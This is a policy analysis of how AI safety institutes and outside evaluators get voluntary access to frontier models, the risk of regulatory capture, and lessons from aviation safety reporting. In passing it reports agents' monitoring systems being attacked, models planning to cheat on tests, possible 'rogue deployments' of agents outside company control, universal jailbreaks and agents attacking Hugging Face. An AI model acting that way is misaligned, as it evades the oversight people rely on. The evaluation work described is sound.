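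| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended | Its view of how good those tests are |

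METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will study how OpenAI's models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that such selective access falls short of what Altman pledged.

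These terms followed some hard bargaining. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they worried about leaking trade secrets. The evaluators have still published some unflattering findings. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report within a month of the October announcement.

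### Why developers let them in

None of these bodies can fine a developer, and developers show them a great deal. Their lack of power to punish cannot explain why their access grew, because it stayed the same throughout. CAISI could not punish anyone in 2024, when it had two agreements, or in May 2026, when it had five. METR has never been able to punish anyone, and its access has become much deeper. The lack of power may still be a condition of access, if developers would have turned away a body that could fine them, but showing that would require a case in which the power changed.

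Other motives could produce the same openness, and they lead to different expectations.

| Possible main reason for sharing | What one would then expect |
|---|---|
| The institute cannot punish | Developers share less with a body that gains penalties, or whose findings lead to penalties elsewhere |
| Technical skill | Access follows the quality of the staff, and a skilled regulator gets it too |
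| Classified knowledge | Access is deepest on weapons and hacking, where governments know things that companies don't |
| Free testing | Developers share most where the results help them to repair a product |
| Reputation | Developers lose interest when nobody hears about the tests |
| Government contracts | Companies that sell to the government share most |
| The wish to avert legislation | Offers cluster around moments when legislation looks likely |

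Narayan's explanation, skill, must be part of the answer, but the American case suggests that skill is not enough. Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and the centre has no permanent director. It can borrow experts from other agencies, so its budget understates its skill. Even so, its reach among American developers looks at least as good as that of the much richer British institute, which suggests that being the home government matters a lot.

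Classified knowledge explains what the tests cover better than it explains how much access the testers get. CAISI concentrates on national security, and the June order puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models count. But METR, a private nonprofit, has read OpenAI's raw reasoning records and has desks at Anthropic.

Developers also benefit from the testing itself. The sums that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest give some idea of what evaluation is worth to a developer, and a government institute provides some of it for free. This would explain why companies reveal their safeguards to testers who will try to break them, but it is a much weaker reason to report a mistake they have already fixed.

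The influence of government contracts is harder to assess. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, The Next Web reports. Anthropic still kept and renegotiated its agreement with CAISI, so the hope of defence work can't be the whole motive, although a company out of favour might cooperate more in order to regain it. WilmerHale expects that provisions of the June order may become part of procurement standards. If they do, a developer that refuses to take part could lose sales.

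CAISI's retreat from publishing in 2026 is a poor test of how much reputation matters, because developers can still advertise the centre's involvement in their system cards.

The wish to avert legislation fits the timing best. The Next Web's reporter reads the May agreements as a way for companies to show cooperation before the government compels it. Several draft bills would have made testing mandatory, and the White House was considering a formal review. The promises of embedded evaluators came after a summer of incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced its four agreements shortly after California sued it over alleged losses of control. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord. Narayan, a minister in Britain, made the threat of regulation fairly plain in August, when he told Reuters that the government was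 open to it if voluntary safeguards fell short.

The Next Web concedes that the administration's preference for light regulation weakens the threat of regulation. Timing is also weak evidence of motive, since a frightening incident both makes legislation more likely and gives a company honest reasons to want outside help. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, as one would expect from either a company that values good tests or one that prefers a weak overseer to a strong one.

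If this motive is strong, the voluntary institutes owe part of their access to a power they do not hold. A developer that shares information to avoid a statute is responding to a possible penalty, like a firm that reports through an immunity channel that operates alongside a regulator. Developers might therefore show a research institute less if its government permanently ruled out legislation.

Developers' own explanations do not settle whether they disclose because the institute cannot punish them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives public accountability as its reason for sharing evidence with evaluators. Some of what it knows would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions instead. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests add a layer of validation, and in November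 it said it hoped assessors would uncover failures it had not anticipated. Neither company cites the absence of penalties in these statements, but the omission proves little because a company would be unlikely to advertise that motive. The case that it matters to developers still rests mostly on inference. The closest to direct support is the Frontier Model Forum's warning about accidental reporting duties.

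The same few companies now deal with AISI and the EU AI Office, so comparing what they give each one beyond its legal entitlement could provide better evidence. If a developer volunteers a version of its model without safeguards to AISI but sends the EU AI Office only the documents that the law requires, the possibility of a fine is a plausible cause. If it treats both alike, skill and usefulness look more important. A change in what developers gave CAISI after June 2026, when its parent department acted against a company whose models CAISI tested, would also help show whether enforcement power affects disclosure.

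### How much of this is candour

The institutes mostly receive access. A developer that provides a model without safeguards lets testers find problems themselves, but does not tell them of any. Sharing raw reasoning records is somewhat closer to candid disclosure, because the records can show that a model suspected a test or planned to cheat, and a developer with something to hide would have reason to withhold them. Answering a questionnaire is closer still, although the answers cover only what the questioner thought to ask.

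The most impressive case so far involves a nonprofit rather than a government. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in its earlier evaluations. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small, though not highly robust, "rogue deployments", in which agents operate outside the company's control. Four competitors thus helped an outsider publish an unwelcome finding about all of them, though even here they were responding to METR's enquiries.

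Neither Narayan's evidence nor AISI's account of its joint work describes a developer volunteering bad news that the institute had not asked about. Such disclosures may still have happened, since both sides would probably keep them confidential.

Embedded evaluators depend less on candour because they may find in the monitoring logs what nobody mentions. They still rely on conversations with staff, but under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

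In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. If the former employee is right about his colleagues, they are afraid of their employer, and an institute would not reassure them by giving up the power to fine.

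## How voluntary access can be narrowed, and how dependence on it can bias an institute

No law requires developers to give AISI their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, and that people in Britain feared Washington alone would review the most advanced systems. Anthropic said the model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

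A wider cause emerged later that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. An American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so if an American review came first, it still left AISI some time for its own tests.

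The White House restored the UK's access in October after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites the Telegraph. Narayan then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. He told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

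The June export controls on Mythos and Fable applied to foreign users. Anthropic could not separate them from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the controls covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes a July briefing in which researchers told MPs not to count on continued access.

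These events show that access can be revoked, but they differ from the usual objection, which is that a developer will punish an institute for an embarrassing finding. Here the developers' own government intervened, citing national security. A British statute would have given Anthropic a legal ground for resisting the US government, but it would also have left the company, which has its headquarters in the US, facing conflicting demands from two governments. The episode is also a problem for defenders of the British arrangement, because AISI's lack of power to fine anyone did not protect its access from a third party.

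### Giving less without refusing

A developer that wants less outside scrutiny can usually limit what a test can find without refusing it, and still truthfully say that the test took place.

| How access shrinks | What becomes hard to establish | What the developer can still say |
|---|---|---|
| The model arrives late | Whether a problem should delay the release | The institute had the model before launch |
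| The testing window is short | Whether rare failures exist | Testers found no way past the safeguards |
| The version is unfinished | Whether the safeguards on sale work | The institute tested this model |
| Internal records are missing | Why the model behaved as it did | Testers could use the model freely |
| Publication needs consent | How serious the findings were | The government has the results |

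With less time to test, testers can be less sure that a safeguard works, even if every attack fails. Suppose they make 300 comparable, independent attempts to get past a safeguard, and all of them fail. They can say with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed no more than about 1% of the time. If they have time for only 30 attempts and all fail, that upper limit rises to nearly 10%. Readers could not tell these two results apart from a summary that says only "no successful attacks".

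Of the tests that Maynard criticised at the Business and Trade Committee hearing in July, those of GPT-5.5 belong in the table's row on unfinished versions, and those of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belong in the row on short windows. His complaint can be true even if, as Narayan answered, AISI carried out a "pretty full set of evaluations". An institute can run every test it planned for a dangerous skill, such as hacking, without learning whether the released product's safeguards work, because a developer can adjust a filter until the day of release and afterwards. Having a late version therefore matters more for testing safeguards than for testing what the model can do.

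Maynard overstated his case when he opened by saying that the institute "is not testing any of these models", since his own examples were of tests. A shortened testing window also doesn't show that a developer was trying to avoid scrutiny, because companies that release models every few months are in a hurry anyway, though the result for the public is much the same whatever the motive.

It is harder for outsiders to tell when internal material is missing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt common terms for levels of access. Black-box testers can only send a model requests and read its replies, white-box testers can examine its internal workings, and grey-box testers have access somewhere in between. A minister who says that AISI tested a model could mean any of these levels.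 A developer can also withhold records of what its models did, as OpenAI did when legislators asked for logs.

AISI could make this kind of narrowing visible without revealing trade secrets. For each model, it could publish the date it received access, how many working days it had, whether the version matched the released one, and which requests the developer turned down. Readers could then see if access periods were getting shorter, and each developer would have a reason not to offer the shortest one.

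### What changed after 2024, and who is still outside

Early complaints about the voluntary system concerned access that developers had not provided. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had yet to give the institute the early access that the British government had announced at its Bletchley Park summit five months earlier. The following month, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued in *Safety first?* that the voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance and that statutory powers should replace it.

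Access then improved without a statute. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that by the end of 2024 it and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). By July 2026, Narayan claimed that AISI had tested all the core recent models from three American developers.

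Developers expanded access in 2024 without being compelled to, but that growth is weak evidence of how long access will last. The absence of legal duties let access expand quickly and also let it contract in September 2026.

Chinese developers are the most important group that Narayan's claim leaves out. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that they increasingly release open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. AISI can then test these models and remove their safeguards without permission, so in one sense it has better access to them than to a closed American model. But it loses the chance to get a fault repaired before millions of people have copies. Narayan told MPs that Britain has no statutory reach over these models. A power to compel access would help only if the developer had staff, assets or a market in Britain that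 it wanted to keep.

### How dependence could bend an institute's judgement

Dependence on voluntary access can lead an institute to withhold findings even if the developer has offered no bribe, made no threat and doesn't know the findings exist. Suppose an institute values continued access to a developer's models at 100 units and thinks that publishing an unwelcome finding would raise the chance of losing that access by 5 percentage points. Publishing then carries an expected loss of 5 units, so the institute will publish only findings it considers worth more than that to the public.

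On this account, an institute that depends on voluntary access still publishes its most serious findings. Its bias would show in how it handles moderately serious ones, for example if it dropped a caveat from a summary or withheld an unflattering comparison between two companies. A few harsh publications are therefore weak evidence that an institute is unbiased.

The best direct testimony about this pressure comes from Rif Saurous, who works at the nonprofit METR. Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. AISI is in a stronger position because the taxpayer gives it about £66 million a year and no developer can put it out of business. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion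 column that recommends AISI to the world, stresses that the institute has no commercial conflicts of interest.

AISI's standing, however, depends on its access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an operating model built around access to the most advanced models before release, and ministers cite that access as something no other country outside America has. An official who upset a developer could therefore lose the government access that it is proud of, so any pressure on AISI to be tactful may well come from within government.

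Hiring from AI companies could also bias the institute. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People tend to trust former colleagues and may hope to work with them again, at several times a civil servant's salary. But an institute that refused to hire them would have trouble understanding the models at all. There is also some evidence against capture. The Mint column says that many AISI staff took a pay cut to join, that they discuss their concerns about new systems in private, and that many want more government intervention. But it also says that they are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, so the public may not hear what they think.

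Relying on the company's own information can bias an institute in a way that is harder to notice. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, coined the term "information capture" to describe how companies can gain control of a regulator's decisions by overwhelming it with technical material that only they have the resources to master. This could happen to an AI institute, since a single test can generate more transcripts than its staff could read. The institute may more often have the opposite problem of seeing only a few documents, chosen by the developer. Either way, it can reach its conclusions honestly but from evidence that someone else selected.

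Helping developers can also bias an institute's assessments. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its privileged access lets it support companies' safety-related decisions. If its testers spend weeks helping a developer strengthen a safeguard and later assess that safeguard, they are partly judging their own work. Accounting firms face the same problem when they advise companies they audit. AISI could reduce the problem by having different people do the advising and the assessing.

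### What it would take to prove capture

All of this describes how bias could arise. It doesn't prove that bias has arisen, though people often treat it as proof. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection they edited, that anyone who alleges capture should give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefits without cancelling them.

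The first step is manageable for AISI. One could say that the public interest requires the institute to publish a finding when it would change what users, buyers or legislators do, unless publication would help attackers more. The next step requires comparing what AISI found with what it released, and outsiders know only what it released. The committee to which Narayan offered further detail could make the comparison if it read the full results in confidence.

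There is also no known evidence of intent, such as a developer cutting a testing window after a hostile report or hinting that it might. The autumn interruption is not such evidence, because the request came from the White House and had nothing to do with what AISI had written.

There is some evidence that dependence on voluntary access has not biased AISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, stated that its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. AISI also contributed to *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report from which Maynard read a warning of "serious, potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. Such general warnings are only weak evidence of independence, because they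 single out no company and some developers' executives say similar things. AISI's disclosure of the limits of its GPT-5.5 test is better evidence, even though the limits themselves seem to count against the institute. Maynard cited AISI's own results as the source for them, and an institute mainly concerned with pleasing OpenAI would have preferred readers not to know that it had been unable to verify the safeguards of a named product.

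This evidence does not show that AISI is captured, either strongly or weakly. That is only limited reassurance, because the confidentiality that protects developers' secrets would also hide most signs of capture.

### Matt Clifford and the missing meeting

In September 2026, two disputes brought the question of the government's closeness to AI developers before Parliament. Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's AI action plan and had advised the prime minister on AI, joined Anthropic as managing director for international affairs. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* says he was to lead the company's work with governments outside North America. He initially planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI.

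Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. In her letter of 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked Narayan how the government had assessed the conflict, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal. She also asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Clifford decided to resign two days later. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes his explanation that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

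The science minister, Chris McDonald, gave the government's reply on ARIA on 18 September and left the questions about AI safety to Narayan. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed on safeguards in August, including recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford would remain as chair until 6 November to allow an orderly handover. Until then, ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic and would report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

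The officials seem to have followed their procedure, but the arrangement they considered adequate lasted only four days once it drew publicity. In a letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the underlying assessment to be published. He also asked how far officials had considered the appearance of a conflict, and whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies.

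Clifford's two positions did conflict, because someone holding both could have used one to benefit the other. Neither committee chair alleged in these letters that he had done so. The case shows that the same people can design British AI policy and sell AI to governments within about a year. It does not show that AISI changed a finding, and it concerns ARIA, which does not test models for the government. Anthropic also declined to submit Mythos 5.1 in the same month it announced Clifford's job, so such appointments do not always come with generous access.

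The other dispute involved AISI directly. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way.

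An overworked office or slow clearance by ministers could explain the delay as easily as a wish to avoid questions, and the committee still called AISI's work "invaluable" in its November report. The delay matters mainly because test results are confidential and staff are under non-disclosure agreements, so parliamentary scrutiny is one of the few ways anyone could discover that an institute had become too lenient with developers.

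### The case for a power to compel access

On 13 July 2026, five days after Narayan's hearing, the Ada Lovelace Institute renewed its argument for legal powers. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identifies harms. The institute accepts that AISI has world-class technical skill, but objects that AISI depends on the companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, so Britain can identify a risk without being able to prevent it.

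A right of access would almost entirely remove one source of bias. In the example above, the institute withheld lesser findings because publishing them raised the chance of losing access by 5 percentage points. If the developer had to provide the model regardless, that added risk would fall towards zero, and the institute would have little reason to withhold them. The right would do less to prevent narrowed access unless the law also specified the model version, the time allowed for testing and the internal records to be provided. A developer could comply with a vague duty by providing an early version with a week's notice. It might also stop offering anything beyond what the law required, which is the risk Narayan wanted reformers to address.

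The government's position has shifted since the hearing, but it has not adopted the proposal. According to IT Pro's *Reports*, Narayan was open to regulation in August, including compulsory testing before release, though he objected to "obsessing only with the mechanism". On 23 September, the day before news of the White House's request broke, Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was still considering the full range of interventions.

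In October ministers went further and proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, AISI will be able to make a comparison that has been missing so far, between how the same developers deal with the institute before and after the government gains a power to compel. It will then be able to see whether they still offer more than the law requires.

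In November, Byrne's committee took a position close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, it wants a statutory regulator, separate from AISI, that can require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks are acceptable. At the end of the month, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for developers to report incidents and for independent experts to assess how well developers manage risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* presents these as proposals for an international agreement in 2027.

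### Boeing and a regulator with full powers

Sceptics of this approach reply that regulators with every power on the list suffer capture too. Their best example is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can demand documents, fine manufacturers, refuse to certify an aircraft and ground a fleet. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software Boeing had added to the flight controls repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

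The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, partly because Boeing had the expertise and the agency lacked the staff. The threat of punishment did not make Boeing candid. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how the software worked, although a jury later acquitted the only pilot whom prosecutors charged.

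This admission alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a regulator that a company deceives has not necessarily bent its judgement in the company's favour. Evidence from a House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes comes closer. The committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. This describes both a decision that shifted towards Boeing's interest and an action by Boeing that could have caused it.

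The Boeing example shows that legal powers don't guarantee an overseer's independence, but it is a much weaker argument for leaving AISI without them. Boeing could not have sold the aircraft to American airlines without giving the FAA access to it, so fear of losing access had little to do with the failure. The FAA's weakness was that it relied on Boeing's employees and Boeing's account of its own product. AISI already shares some of that weakness, and it has no right to insist on seeing anything. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, with penalties for withholding it, and by prohibiting them from interfering with the employees who carry out the agency's work.

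## Why accident investigators are kept apart from enforcers

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the NTSB leads the investigation, not the FAA. The NTSB can make Boeing hand over its records but cannot fine Boeing for what they contain. For half a century, aviation has kept the power to compel information separate from the power to punish. Aviation also has channels for reporting mistakes that caused no accident, and these have produced a very large record of near misses.

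### Investigation without blame

The separation rests on Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted the annex in 1951. The tenth edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of an investigation and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." The thirteenth edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), keeps that objective.

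Under the 2010 text, the investigating authority must be independent, and its work must stay separate from any proceedings about blame. ICAO suggests that different experts run the investigation and the proceedings. Investigators must have unhampered access to the wreckage, flight recorders and air traffic records. Countries must investigate a serious incident involving an aircraft of more than 2,250 kg even if nobody was hurt, because in ICAO's view a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result.

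A country may not release witness statements, cockpit recordings, medical details, crew conversations or the investigators' own opinions for any purpose other than accident investigation, unless its judicial authorities decide that disclosure outweighs the harm to the current investigation and later ones. A note explains that if information people gave voluntarily appears in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings, later witnesses may no longer speak openly, and flight safety would suffer. ICAO states this as an expectation and offers no figures. Defenders of a separate AI institute make the same argument.

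Annex 13 protects investigation records, not people or facts. Police can interview the same pilot the investigators did, and a court can have experts examine the same wreckage. ICAO expects the two inquiries to coordinate at the crash site, and investigators who suspect sabotage must tell the security authorities immediately. A pilot who talks frankly to an investigator can still go to prison for what happened, but Annex 13 makes it unlikely that the conversation itself will lead to a conviction.

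### A board that can compel but not fine

The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says that Congress separated the board from the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, and that the board has been independent since April 1975. According to the act, the board would have to criticise other agencies and their officials, which Congress thought no agency could do properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from them.

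So Congress was at least as worried about capture as about witnesses being afraid to talk. Separation from the regulator still matters for preventing capture. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations in March. The FAA manages that airspace, so an investigator working there would have had to make this finding about their own employer.

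The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. But the board may not regulate anyone or start enforcement action, and its recommendations are not binding. Under federal law, no part of its accident report can be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over matters mentioned in the report.

That bar excludes only the board's conclusions, chiefly its finding of probable cause. Courts admit individual investigators' factual reports, and investigators may testify to facts they gathered, though not to their opinions. The FAA also takes part in investigations and can open its own case based on what it learns. A manufacturer that gives the NTSB a damaging test result should therefore expect it to resurface in a lawsuit or an FAA case.

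Companies still have a reason to help. The NTSB invites organisations with technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to join an investigation as parties, provided they don't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. A party finds out early what went wrong with its product, and it can lose this access if it breaks the rules.

An accident in 2024 tested these arrangements. On 5 January a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 flown by Alaska Airlines, and the NTSB later determined that four bolts meant to secure it were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Two months after the accident, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not given investigators the names of everyone on the team that worked on such panels, or any record of the work. Boeing then supplied the names and said it believed no record existed.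 In June the NTSB restricted Boeing's access to the investigation after the company discussed it with reporters.

The NTSB could not fine Boeing, but separating the investigator from the enforcer did not remove the risk of action by the FAA, the Justice Department or the passengers' lawyers. In this case, the NTSB's power to compel disclosure mattered more than its inability to punish. Homendy also wrote to the senators that attention to individual workers' names could discourage them from coming forward, and that the board would protect the identities of those who did.

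### Why pilots report to NASA

Investigators arrive after an event that somebody has noticed, so aviation needed another way to learn about near misses. This became clear in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* reports that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic instruction, descended too soon and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines.

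The FAA started its own reporting programme in April 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The programme asked pilots to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA soon concluded that it would work better if NASA received and analysed the reports, since this would keep reporters anonymous and increase the flow of information. NASA does a great deal of aeronautical research, so its staff could understand the reports, and it has no authority over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976, and the FAA still pays for it. The FAA's *NASA Reporting* credits much of the system's success to a committee of people from across the industry, who helped develop it from the start.

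Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude and descends before meeting another aircraft. The pilot fills in a NASA form explaining what happened and why. An analyst who knows that branch of aviation reads it and may call the pilot with questions. NASA then detaches the strip with the pilot's name, stamps the date on it and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The analyst removes anything else that could identify the pilot, and NASA adds the account to a database that anyone can search. If the account points to a hazard, such as two radio beacons with confusingly similar names, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but cannot order anyone to act.

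The pilot gets two kinds of protection. One is a use restriction, which stops the FAA from using the report itself in an enforcement case. The other is a waiver of the penalty, and it matters when the FAA finds out some other way, for instance because a controller saw the climb on radar. The pilot can then produce the receipt. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not suspend the licence or impose a fine if these conditions hold:

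- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

NASA does not keep reports about crimes or accidents confidential. It passes them on with the reporter's name attached, sending reports about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports about accidents to the NTSB and the FAA.

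Supporters of a separate AI institute can fairly cite NASA's role, because the FAA itself decided that an enforcer was the wrong recipient. But the waiver would not benefit a pilot who had no penalty to fear, and many pilots think of filing as a kind of insurance against penalties. This arrangement, a reporting channel with immunity alongside a regulator, came out best in the earlier comparison of what a developer gains and loses by disclosing.

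Pilots and others have used the reporting system. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins, and the FAA and others had responded to 108 of the bulletins, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month in the early period and 8,841 a month in 2023. *CALLBACK*, the system's NASA newsletter, says the monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000 and the total has passed 2.3 million.

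Alerts have not grown in proportion to reports. NASA issued one for every 11 reports in the first quarter, but only about one for every 280 over the life of the system. Many later reports presumably describe hazards already reported, and much of the recent growth is copies forwarded from airlines' own reporting programmes. One report of a new hazard can be more useful than a thousand of an old one, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much anyone has learned.

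### Denmark's protected channel inside the regulator

Denmark got its pilots and controllers to report directly to its civil aviation authority, which enforces the rules, rather than to a neutral agency.

The reform followed a failure of confidentiality. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports, according to *Learning from Incidents* (2007), a conference talk by Christensen, one of the authority's directors. Airlines protested, and in 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) draws on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the state's air traffic control company. He said controllers were not reporting cases where two aircraft had come too close together because they feared sanctions, particularly if they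 were partly to blame. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association explained the problem on prime-time television, and the following year Parliament changed the law unanimously.

The new law made reporting compulsory, so a pilot or controller who stays silent about an incident can be fined. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline over the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also exempts the reports from freedom of information requests and makes it an offence for an official to reveal a reporter's identity. Naviair's investigators may give management a name only for gross negligence, substance abuse or a doubt about competence, which might lead to retraining. Nørbjerg thinks gross negligence and substance abuse are extremely rare in aviation incidents.

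Pilots and controllers also watch each other. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. This is much like the race among cartel members to confess, except that everyone who reports can keep immunity.

| Reports counted | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 in the last year | 980 in the first year |
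| Controllers' reports of aircraft too close together | 15 in the last year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Pilots' reports of operational events | The older voluntary reports | More than 75% higher over two years |
| All reports to the authority | Down by half between 1996 and 1998 | About 3,700 a year until 2007 |

The controllers' figures come from Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), which relies on Nørbjerg. The second row is a better guide to what changed than the often-cited jump from 15 to 980. Both rows have the same figure for the earlier year, so controllers had probably been reporting almost nothing but the most serious events. Their reports of those events roughly tripled. The pilots' figures come from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

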